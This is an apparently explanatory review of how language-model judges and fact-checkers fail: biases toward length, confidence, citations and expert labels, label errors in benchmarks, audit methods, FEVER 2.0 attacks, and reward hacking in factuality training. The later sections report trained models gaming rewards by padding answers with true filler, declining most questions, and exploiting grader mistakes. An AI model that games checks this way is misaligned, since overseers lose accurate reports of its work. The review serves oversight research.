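Early language-model judges were known for preferring long answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, and found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge).

But the answers in such a test differ in quality as well as length, which can hide a judge's preference for longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), where one answer was an expanded version of the other, three of five judges preferred the longer version. Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds similar differences among reward models, which score answers during training. One older reward model picked the right solution to a maths problem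 84% of the time when it was the wordier option and 50% when it was the shorter one. For a newer model the figures were 56% and 81%, so no single correction for length would suit both.

The evidence on confident tone is thinner. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that models rated job candidates lower for hedging their answers, although the technical content was identical. The study used few examples and old models. Judges may also fail to notice when a hedge disappears. *FACTWASH* (2026) tests whether judges catch notes in an AI system's memory that turn hearsay into fact. On notes from a real system, a judge missed 14 of the 20 that a human had flagged. Its explanations show that it considered these notes accurate because the core fact had survived. Moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A checker's verdict may depend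 entirely on the difference between "a colleague thinks the tests passed" and "the tests passed".

Citations also affect verdicts. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, made-up citations or none. Adding either kind of citation raised error rates. Made-up citations on true claims raised them most, by 3 to 22 points, so the models weren't simply believing any claim that had a reference. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

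Source labels have a stronger effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as an ordinary person's, a language model's and of unknown origin. With GPT-4o, moving the "expert" label from one answer to the other changed how often it chose the first answer by 18 points. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the label, so an overseer who checks them for this bias will mostly miss it.

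Judges are vulnerable to this even when they have access to evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let four judges inspect the results of an AI agent's work, for example by running code or querying a database. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the work in deference to the expert.

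In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, by another model's classification, the two Claude judges investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it in deference to an expert. Deferring is often sensible, and would have been reasonable if they had found nothing decisive. A note that claimed a fault moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than one that merely asked it to check for a fault. Developers who pass a first reviewer's opinion to a judge should therefore tell the judge what to check without revealing what the reviewer concluded.

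Models probably prefer their own answers less than early studies suggested. A judge may favour its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, rather than because it recognizes its own style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this, and measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on a set of maths problems. On multiple-choice exam questions, however, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference. The two causes lead to the same wrong verdict but need different remedies. Hiding the author's style might remove a preference for it, but missing knowledge requires better evidence or a different judge.

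Most of these experiments asked judges to compare or grade answers rather than check a claim against a passage. Their results justify testing a fact-checking judge for the same faults, but they are a poor guide to how often those faults will occur.

### Four tests for an AI overseer

An overseer can look for all these shortcuts by changing the judge's input and checking whether the verdict changes. A few hundred claims with known verdicts are enough to start. Some should concern private or invented facts, such as the contents of an agent's logs.

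The first step is to run each claim several times to measure ordinary noise. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* measures how much verdicts change when only the order of the evidence changes, and uses this as the noise baseline for every other difference. But a consistent judge can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly consistent when they repeated a test but strongly favoured an answer based on whether it came first or second.

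One test **hides the evidence** by replacing the passages with text of similar length on another subject, so the right verdict is "not enough information" (NEI). A cautious judge may pass this test but still let memory influence its verdict when it has real evidence, so it helps to also make the judge guess between "supported" and "refuted". If the guesses are good on public facts but no better than chance on private ones, the judge is probably using memory. If they are good on both, the wording of the claims is probably giving the answers away. Training a small model on only the test's claims and labels will help confirm this, because it checks the test rather than the judge.

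An **evidence-only test** gives the checker the evidence without the claim and forces it to guess the verdict. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) treats evidence-only and claim-only prediction as separate biases in FEVER. If the guesses beat chance, the evidence gives away the label, perhaps because it includes somebody else's verdict or because the passages for false claims are longer.

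**Swapping the evidence.** This test uses groups of four, as in the symmetric test. For the invented claim that a drug cut hospital admissions by 40%, the tester writes a second version of the trial report that gives 14%, and a second claim to match. The judge checks each claim against each report, and a group counts as a success only if all four verdicts are right. A judge that ignores the evidence will get half of the pairs right but no complete groups, and one that guesses between two verdicts will complete about one group in 16. The new figure should be plausible, because a judge has some reason to distrust an absurd source.

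One way to test for shortcuts is to change a fact in a claim without changing its style. If 40% becomes 14% while the length, tone and citations stay the same, the verdict should change. The reverse test keeps the 40% and rewrites everything around it, with more confidence, more words, an irrelevant citation or a note that an expert approved it. The verdict should then stay the same. The edits should turn false claims into true ones as often as the reverse. If every edited claim is false, traces of the editing will give away the label, as the phrase "did not" did in FEVER.

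| Test | Right result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the evidence | NEI, and guesses no better than chance | Memory, or giveaway wording |
| Hide the claim | Guesses no better than chance | Leaked verdicts, or patterns in the evidence |
| Swap the evidence | The verdict follows the evidence | Memory, or reliance on the claim |
| Change one fact | The verdict changes | Judging by general resemblance |
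| Change only the style | The verdict stays the same | Length, tone, citations or authority |

The direction of the changes can be more informative than their number. Suppose 8 verdicts in 100 change when only the order of the passages changes, and 10 change when the claims are worded more confidently. The totals are similar, but if 9 of those 10 moved towards "supported", the confident wording is probably influencing the judge, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

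An overseer should repeat the tests whenever the judge changes, even to another model in the same family. Norman and colleagues found that an answer's position had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the two most affected of the 21 judges.

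## Getting reliable labels to score the checker against

Developers can test a checker only on claims whose correct verdicts they already know. People usually supply these verdicts, or labels, and get some wrong, as FEVER's annotators did. As checkers improve, wrong labels account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

### How wrong labels blur a comparison

Suppose two checkers label 1,000 claims as supported or unsupported. One is right about 92% of them and the other about 95%, but 70 of the reference labels (7%) are wrong. Each checker's score is the number of its verdicts that match the labels:

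score = 930 − (E − S) + S = 930 − E + 2S

E is the number of claims the checker gets wrong, and S is the number of those errors that match a wrong label. The checker disagrees with E − S of the 930 correct labels and agrees with S of the 70 wrong ones.

| Wrong labels repeated by each checker | Score of the 92% checker | Score of the 95% checker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 (chance) | 86.2% | 88.8% |
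| 19 and 4 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| 40 and 4 | 93.0% | 88.8% |

If the checkers' errors match the label errors only by chance, the measured gap shrinks slightly, from 3 points to 2.6, and a developer needs about a third more claims to detect it. But if the worse checker repeats 15 more of the wrong labels than the better one, the two tie, and with any more than that the worse checker scores higher. This could easily happen if its training data came from the same annotators.

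### Mistakes and ambiguity in published benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including SciFact and the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Each label records whether a document supports a statement. They had already used a language model to remove statements that can't be checked in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation."

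Reading an example carefully took about four minutes, so they used models to choose which ones people should inspect:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. The researchers kept the examples on which at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations using three separate prompts. These asked whether the explanation covered the whole statement, whether it led to the stated verdict and whether each step was sound. Only examples that passed all three went forward.
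3. Two people read each of the 344 remaining examples. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

The readers found that 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The models were clearly wrong in only 68. The readers' answers initially matched on 52.4% of the examples, and they reviewed 171 cases again to rule out careless mistakes.

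The ambiguous examples fell into four main groups:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | The document omits a person's full name, but the statement gives it |
| Linguistic | 30% | A company says "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the statement calls this an apology |
| Knowledge | 20% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the statement names the matching Spanish letter, ñ |
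| Numerical | 10% | The document gives 1000.3, and the statement gives 1000 |

More careful annotators would fix the wrong labels but not the ambiguous ones. Someone has to decide how much rounding or background knowledge the checker may allow, and not all the benchmarks follow the same rules. An overseer should write such rules down before collecting labels, and separately score the cases the rules don't settle.

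Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the rankings. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, had ranked second of nine with a macro-F1 of 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 72.7. On the cleaned data, o1 scored 85.4 and MiniCheck 81.2, which put MiniCheck fifth. Two of the three models that overtook it finished less than two points ahead, so the change relative to o1 is more important than the drop in rank.

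Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found an even larger shift. They estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong in samples from four datasets, including 8.1% for VitaminC. After they corrected the labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models. DeBERTa, which had been trained on the datasets' uncorrected labels, fell from second to eighth, much like the worse checker in the example above.

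In both studies, people inspected only examples where a model had disagreed with the label, so mistakes that the models shared with the annotators stayed in the data. In Nahum's study, GPT-4 was one of the four models whose combined verdict determined which examples people inspected. Every correction moved a label towards that verdict, so the corrections were bound to favour GPT-4. They are probably sound, though, because two experts made them without seeing the original label or the models' answer.

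Seo and colleagues left the four models they used to select examples out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. On the ambiguous examples, o1 scored only 9.4 against the original labels, less than the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B (13.5) and MiniCheck (30.9). Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks treat ambiguity differently, but the selection method also explains o1's low score. An example could enter this set only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were likely to disagree with it too.

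A developer can estimate how many wrong labels such a review misses by also checking a random sample of the labels the checker agreed with. If a checker agrees with 900 of 1,000 labels, and people find 4 wrong labels in a sample of 200 from those 900, then about 18 of the 900 are wrong. Seo's team could have missed shared mistakes like these, so the share of bad labels they found is a minimum for their sample. They also warn against applying that share to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data.

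Developers who read their checkers' failures report similar problems. *DEFAME* (2024), which describes a checker for text and images, examined 119 apparent errors and found that the most common cause was confusion between similar labels, such as "refuted" and "misleading". Some reference labels were wrong. *FIRE* (2024), which describes a checker that searches repeatedly, also lists false labels among the causes of its apparent errors, along with "claims" that consist only of a name.

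### Specialists working alone

Labels are hardest to get right when only a specialist can check the claim, and an overseer of advanced AI will often face such claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists check deep research reports, the long surveys of technical literature that AI agents write.

The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own area, received a report on each, and chose the three they felt most confident checking. They labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and the researchers later combined the last two labels into "unsupported". The test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports, so if each student labelled three reports, there were only five students.

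To measure the specialists' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the sentences. Of these, 23 were true, narrow claims with a citation that the researchers had confirmed, and the other 120 contained a planted error. One edit swapped two soil studies' authors. Another changed one antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300, and a third turned one factor among several into the "primary factor". Planting errors takes little work because the researcher only has to confirm that the edit made the sentence wrong.

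The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right (87 of 143). They accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many of the true claims they got right. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. A month later, when the researchers showed them how the claims had been made, they agreed with the intended answers 99.3% of the time, so faulty test claims don't explain the low score.

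If a benchmark's ordinary labels were this unreliable, a perfect checker would score only about 61% accuracy. Adding a second specialist may not help much. In a pilot, a difficult claim could take hours, and people from slightly different specialties often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement but not necessarily accuracy.

### Making the checker argue for a correction

Huang and colleagues' alternative, Audit-then-Score, treats the labels as open to challenge:

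1. Specialists label the claims, which gives the first version of the benchmark.
2. A checker, called the challenger, judges the same claims.
3. Where it disagrees with a label, it must submit its verdict with evidence and reasons.
4. An auditor compares this case with the existing one and changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
5. The challenger receives its score after the labels have been updated. Each version of the benchmark is kept, so that later scores can refer to a fixed set of labels.

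The same specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. The researchers didn't tell them how good the challengers were.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Hidden claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
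| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose agent that can search the web, and DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own checker. Building the whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, but the three audits together took about half as long as the original labelling. A team with less time could audit fewer disagreements. When the researchers replayed the process with a random three quarters of the disagreements audited in each round, accuracy reached 89.5%, compared with 76.2% when one quarter were audited.

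### Do people audit better than they label?

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as labellers working alone. Their breakdown of the first audit shows where the improvement came from. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Specialist alone | Challenger | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
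| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The challenger was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%. Copying its answers would have raised the specialists' accuracy from 61% to 73%. Their own judgement raised it further, to 80%, because they accepted most of the challenger's corrections and rejected most of its mistakes. This is evidence that people can audit well, but choosing between two answers, with evidence for each, is easier than starting with only the claim.

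Repeated exposure could also explain part of the gain. The specialists returned to the same claims over several rounds, and no comparison group relabelled them without a challenger. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last waves of the experiment, which they attribute to practice. That gain is much smaller than the 20 points in the first DeepFact audit, but the tasks and people differed too much to compare the two directly.

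There was no improvement on any of the 16 claims that both the specialist and the challenger got wrong. This does not rule out an effect of exposure, because Audit-then-Score sends only disputed claims to the auditor, and the specialists may have had no reason to reconsider most of the 16.

Because 84% of the hidden claims are false, a specialist could also score higher by becoming more suspicious. Suspicion can't explain the whole rise, since the final score was 130 right and rejecting every claim would get only 120. But a specialist could reach 130 while getting only 10 of the 23 true claims right. An overseer who uses hidden claims should include about as many true ones as false ones, and report the share of errors caught separately from the share of true claims wrongly rejected.

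A better experiment would divide specialists into three groups. One would relabel the claims unaided, one would see the challenger's sources but not its verdict, and one would carry out the full audit. Comparing the groups would separate the effects of a second look, better evidence and the challenger's argument. Each round would use new hidden claims.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The researchers based their planted errors on mistakes they had found in real reports, and some natural errors look much like the planted ones. One report contained a small factual error of the kind an editor could easily plant. It listed Natural Questions among datasets whose questions require combining several facts, although questions in that dataset generally need only one.

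Other natural errors are harder to imitate. One report described reinforcement learning as "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The specialist labelled this inconclusive because recent reviews didn't establish it. Reaching that verdict requires surveying the field and judging what "most promising" means, whereas a checker can catch each of the published examples of planted errors by reading one or two cited studies. The true hidden claims were also unusually simple, because the researchers had chosen them for their narrow scope.

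The 90.9% is therefore probably too high for the benchmark's broad claims. By the final labels, 27% of the sentences without planted errors were unsupported, and an overseer could use these to make a more realistic test. Several specialists would first have to confirm them independently, so the test would lack the main advantage of planted errors, their low cost.

### When the auditor is a model

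Huang and colleagues also had their three challengers audit one another. Every combination did better on the hidden claims than the audited model did alone. A weaker model auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse, so the researchers suggest that auditors are limited more by the available evidence than by their ability to weigh it.

If this held generally, an overseer could use a cheap model to audit an expensive one. But the three agents were similar. All used OpenAI models, two used the same model version, and two were versions of DeepFact-Eval. When the auditor and the challenger make the same mistake, there is no dispute to audit and the wrong label stays. Over repeated rounds, the benchmark could drift towards whatever these models agree on.

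The researchers plan to have models do most future audits, with two safeguards. They will keep measuring accuracy on the hidden claims, and experts will re-audit the benchmark once models have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. These should catch a general decline or a burst of bad changes. Neither would reliably catch a shared mistake if the hidden claims don't cover that kind of mistake, because an undisputed label doesn't count as a change. So experts should also review a random sample of undisputed labels.

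Requiring both a human and a model to approve each change made little difference. It raised accuracy from about 86% to 88% in the second audit and lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, presumably because it blocked good corrections as well as bad ones.

Using a model's verdicts as labels without auditing them is riskier. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had two people recheck 300 claims that VeriScore had labelled, without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Such errors can change which language model appears most truthful. In one comparison in *Verify with Caution* (2025), human labels gave GPT-3 a lower error rate than Flan-UL2 (76.2% against 79.4%), while a version of MiniCheck reversed the order (72.5% against 70.0%).

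### A checker that helped write its own answer key

DeepFact-Eval works more like a literature reviewer than the older checkers do. It reads the whole report to understand the claim, plans several broad searches and summarizes the documents it finds. It then uses detailed questions to check each document for points the summary may have left out. If the evidence still isn't enough, it searches again, up to a set limit. It then gives a verdict with reasons.

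With GPT-4.1, it matched 83.4% of the benchmark's final labels. SAFE matched 55.9%, VeriScore 52.5% and FIRE 58.5%. All three did worse than answering "supported" every time, which would have scored about 60%. SAFE judges facts from short search excerpts. The three systems tended to reject claims when their searches failed, and one failed sub-claim was enough to reject a whole sentence. Two general research agents did better, at about 69%.

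Because of the extra work, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher, the better of the two research agents. Checking ten related claims together cut DeepFact-Eval's cost to $0.21 per claim and lowered its accuracy to 76.3%, which was still higher than any rival's.

But DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison. It challenged the labels in two of the three audits, so the final labels include corrections it proposed. SmolAgents was the only rival that also challenged them. The researchers didn't give the others a turn because none had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. This advantage probably doesn't account for all of DeepFact-Eval's 14-point lead over the best rival, but a fairer test would let every checker challenge the labels before scoring any checker.

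The researchers also tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, whose labels it didn't help write. It disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, for an accuracy of 84.6%. In 12 of these cases, the dataset's own evidence didn't justify the label. Experts compared the two sides' reasoning on the other 17 without knowing which was which. They could decide only 10, and preferred DeepFact-Eval's answer in 4 of those. Huang and colleagues estimate its true accuracy at 94.7%, which counts it as right on all 12 poorly supported labels and on 40% of the cases the experts couldn't decide. Counting only the 4 cases experts decided in its favour gives 86.7%. The researchers didn't recheck the 159 labels it agreed with, so rechecking could only raise its estimated accuracy.

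Some of the disputed labels look wrong. SciFact labels as supported the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. But the cited study's finding of no convincing link applies only to common variants of the gene, and a rare mutation in it is known to raise the risk. Other labels may have become outdated. A 2011 study supported the claim that ADHD medication doesn't increase serious heart problems in younger adults, but a 2024 study with a longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. If a benchmark records the evidence and date behind each label, later reviewers can tell an annotator's mistake from a change in the science.

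## Claims written or trained to pass the check

A checker can score well on carefully labelled claims and still fail when people write claims to get past it. Fact-checking researchers tested this with a competition in 2019. AI developers create much stronger pressure of the same kind when they use a checker's score as a reward in training.

### FEVER 2.0: build, break, fix

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition between builders, breakers and fixers. Builders submitted checkers for the original FEVER task. With the four best checkers from 2018 and a baseline, this made eight. Breakers then wrote up to 1,000 new claims each, divided equally between supported, refuted and NEI (not enough information). While writing, they could submit 50 claims twice a day and see how every checker scored. Fixers received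 half of the new claims to help them repair their checkers, and the organisers kept the other half for testing.

The organisers scored each attack by its potency:

potency(a) = cₐ × average over checkers of (1 − f(s, a))

Here f(s, a) is the FEVER score of checker s on the claims in attack a, and cₐ is the share of those claims that are valid, meaning grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules. If 80% of an attack's claims are valid and two checkers score 40% and 20% on them, its potency is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The matching score for a checker is its resilience, an average of its FEVER scores that gives more weight to attacks with more valid claims:

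resilience(s) = Σₐ cₐ f(s, a) / Σₐ cₐ

The weighting matters because it is easy to "defeat" a checker with a mislabelled claim. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues) introduced both measures and tested several automatic attacks. The attack that lowered scores most had an average loss of 66%, but only 34% of the claims it produced were valid. Its potency was therefore 22%, about half that of ordinary FEVER claims. Even this figure may be too high, because the formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across valid and invalid claims, and nearly all the errors here could have been on invalid ones.

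All eight checkers in the competition did much worse on the new claims. The checker from a team called DOMLIN had the highest score on ordinary FEVER claims, 68.5%, and a resilience of 35.8%. Papelo was the most resilient, at 37.3%, but had the second-lowest score on ordinary claims, so those scores were a poor guide to resilience.

The checkers had particular trouble with claims that required several steps, reasoning about dates, or comparing quantities. On multi-step claims they got 52% of verdicts right on average, but their FEVER score, which also requires the right evidence, was 32%. On one group of reworded claims they got 43% of verdicts right, but never with the right evidence. These groups were small, with 9 to 130 claims each.

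Only one team, CUNLP, submitted a repaired checker. The team added a component for finding evidence across several pages and arithmetic rules for dates, so the repair was more than retraining on the new claims. Resilience rose by 3.7 points to 36.6%, still slightly below Papelo's, and the ordinary FEVER score rose by 1.7 points. But the team had designed the repair around its own attacks, which also counted towards the resilience score. *DeSePtion* (2020), the team's later paper, reports that it contributed 1,000 claims. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the repair would work against attacks designed by others. Researchers have since fooled newer checkers too.

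### When the checker's score is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Any habit that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it makes the answers more truthful. The breakers in FEVER 2.0 had to think of each claim and could try 100 a day, but a model in training gets a score for every answer and doesn't need to plan an attack.

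Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this method to make a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more factual. They first sped up VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each, from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. Their reward was:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. The first term is close to factual precision, the share of claims with support. The second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, with W equal to 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1.

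The researchers trained the model with different versions of this reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. GPT-4o determined the win rate by comparing the trained models' answers with the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
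| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Precision alone rose by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers even less often. In an early experiment, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

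The version with precision and relevance looks best overall, but all of these figures come from other models because the researchers considered human checking too expensive.

### How easy true claims hide a false one

The reward favours claims that are true but don't address the question, which are often called filler. Suppose three of the four sub-claims in the invented answer about a drug trial are true, but the fourth says the drug cut admissions by 40% when it cut them by 14%. The model could add six safe statements about clinical trials in general, such as that they test treatments on volunteers. It could also delete or correct the false figure.

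The table uses Chen and colleagues' reward with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, assuming that only the padded answer loses the relevance bonus.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F/(T + 1) | With relevance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Six filler claims added | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| False claim deleted | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| False claim corrected | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

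Padding raises precision from 75% to 90% but leaves the false claim in place. Without the relevance bonus, the padded answer gets a higher reward than the corrected one. This happens because of the 1 in the denominator, which prevents division by zero but also makes a short, fully accurate answer score lower than a long one.

The relevance bonus ranks the corrected answer first again, but not if the other answer is padded with too many filler claims. The bonus adds at most 0.1, and with 17 filler claims the padded answer would score 0.91 without any bonus.

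### What the replication found

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, retrained models with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues'. None of the methods fully reproduced its published results. When the replication team applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them in the same way, none made the model substantially more factual.

For each method that gave long answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies, or about two fifths, contained filler. When the team asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The precision term for this answer was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Across the biographies from Chen and colleagues' method, the reward rose with the number of filler claims.

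The untrained model already padded its biographies. A filter for relevance removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of them, compared with 1.1 from each biography by the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method. The replication therefore doesn't show that training on the reward taught the models to pad. It does show that the reward favours filler and that VeriScore, used as a test, can't detect it. The falling win rates in the original experiment are better evidence of the effect of training.

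The replication also trained Chen and colleagues' model with and without the relevance term and found no measurable benefit from it. This is only weak evidence against the term, because each run used about a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. A longer run might have produced more padding and more benefit from discouraging it.

A model can raise its score by declining to answer as well as by padding. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average if it answers, so it does better by declining whenever p is below two thirds. In four of the replication's KnowRL runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. This didn't happen in a fifth run, which used the published settings and preparatory training.

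The published KnowRL model had a milder form of the problem. It declined 93% of 500 short factual questions, up from 10% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure counts only the questions the model answered.

### Binary rewards and calibration-aware training

If partial credit makes padding worthwhile, a developer can stop giving it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) score an answer 1 if a judge finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In the drug example, the original answer gets 0 for its false figure, with or without padding, provided the judge finds the trial results. The corrected and shortened answers get 1.

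They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with this binary reward and with a continuous one based on VeriScore. In long answers, 45.8% of claims were wrong after the binary reward and 51.7% after the continuous one. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with the continuous one.

The researchers' claim that a binary reward inherently resists exploitation is too strong, because an answer made up entirely of filler gets a reward of 1, and so does "I don't know". Long answers are also at a disadvantage, because every extra claim is another chance to fail. The main safeguard is a second term in training, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. This seems to have worked, since the model's long answers kept nearly the same number of correct claims.

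The judge also doesn't penalize a false claim if no retrieved document mentions it, so training could favour errors that are hard to look up. But the final test counted unsupported claims as errors, and the error rate still fell, so the model can't have mainly learned to make errors of this kind.

*Only Say What You Know* uses fact-checking to build training examples rather than a reward. A model writes its reasoning and an answer, and VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. A program labels each step reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to drop or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The model then trains on these examples, so it learns to label its own reasoning and adjust its answer to match. The goal of this calibration-aware training is for the model to commit only to well-supported claims.

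The table compares the methods by their average F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, over five benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

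Calibration-aware training did best for all four models. The binary and continuous rewards were nearly tied, but this measure wouldn't show the loss of general quality that Chen, Asai and colleagues found with the continuous reward.

The researchers fixed the training examples in advance, so the model could not search for answers that VeriScore wrongly accepts, as it could if VeriScore were used as a reward. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any error it makes consistently would make the results look better than they are. Filler would in principle pass the check too, but padding probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the full version of the method made the Qwen models' answers 56% to 63% shorter. For the two smaller models, that version included further training from a larger one.

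### Why a fixed test set goes out of date

Developers usually measure a checker's error rate once, on a fixed set of claims. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that this rate also depends on the model being checked, because a model can learn to favor the wrong answers that the checker accepts over those it rejects.

Suppose a model makes 100 false claims, of which 95 are ordinary mistakes that the checker catches and 5 are of a kind that it always misses. The checker's miss rate is 5%. After training, the model makes 5 ordinary mistakes and 20 of the other kind, so the checker misses 20 of 25 false claims, or 80%. The checker hasn't changed and would still miss 5% on the old test set. Four times as many false claims now get through, even though the model makes far fewer in total.

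Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues observed this kind of drift (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding answers according to a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. One model graded the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect the training.

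On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two training graders, wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The gap between 10.3% and 39% means little, because the first figure covers all criteria and the second covers only newly credited ones. But the rise from 39% to 65% is good evidence that the model was adapting to the grader's mistakes.

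Training produced more grading mistakes, but the kinds of mistake hardly changed. The grader accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or only matched its general topic, or it read in things that the answer hadn't said.

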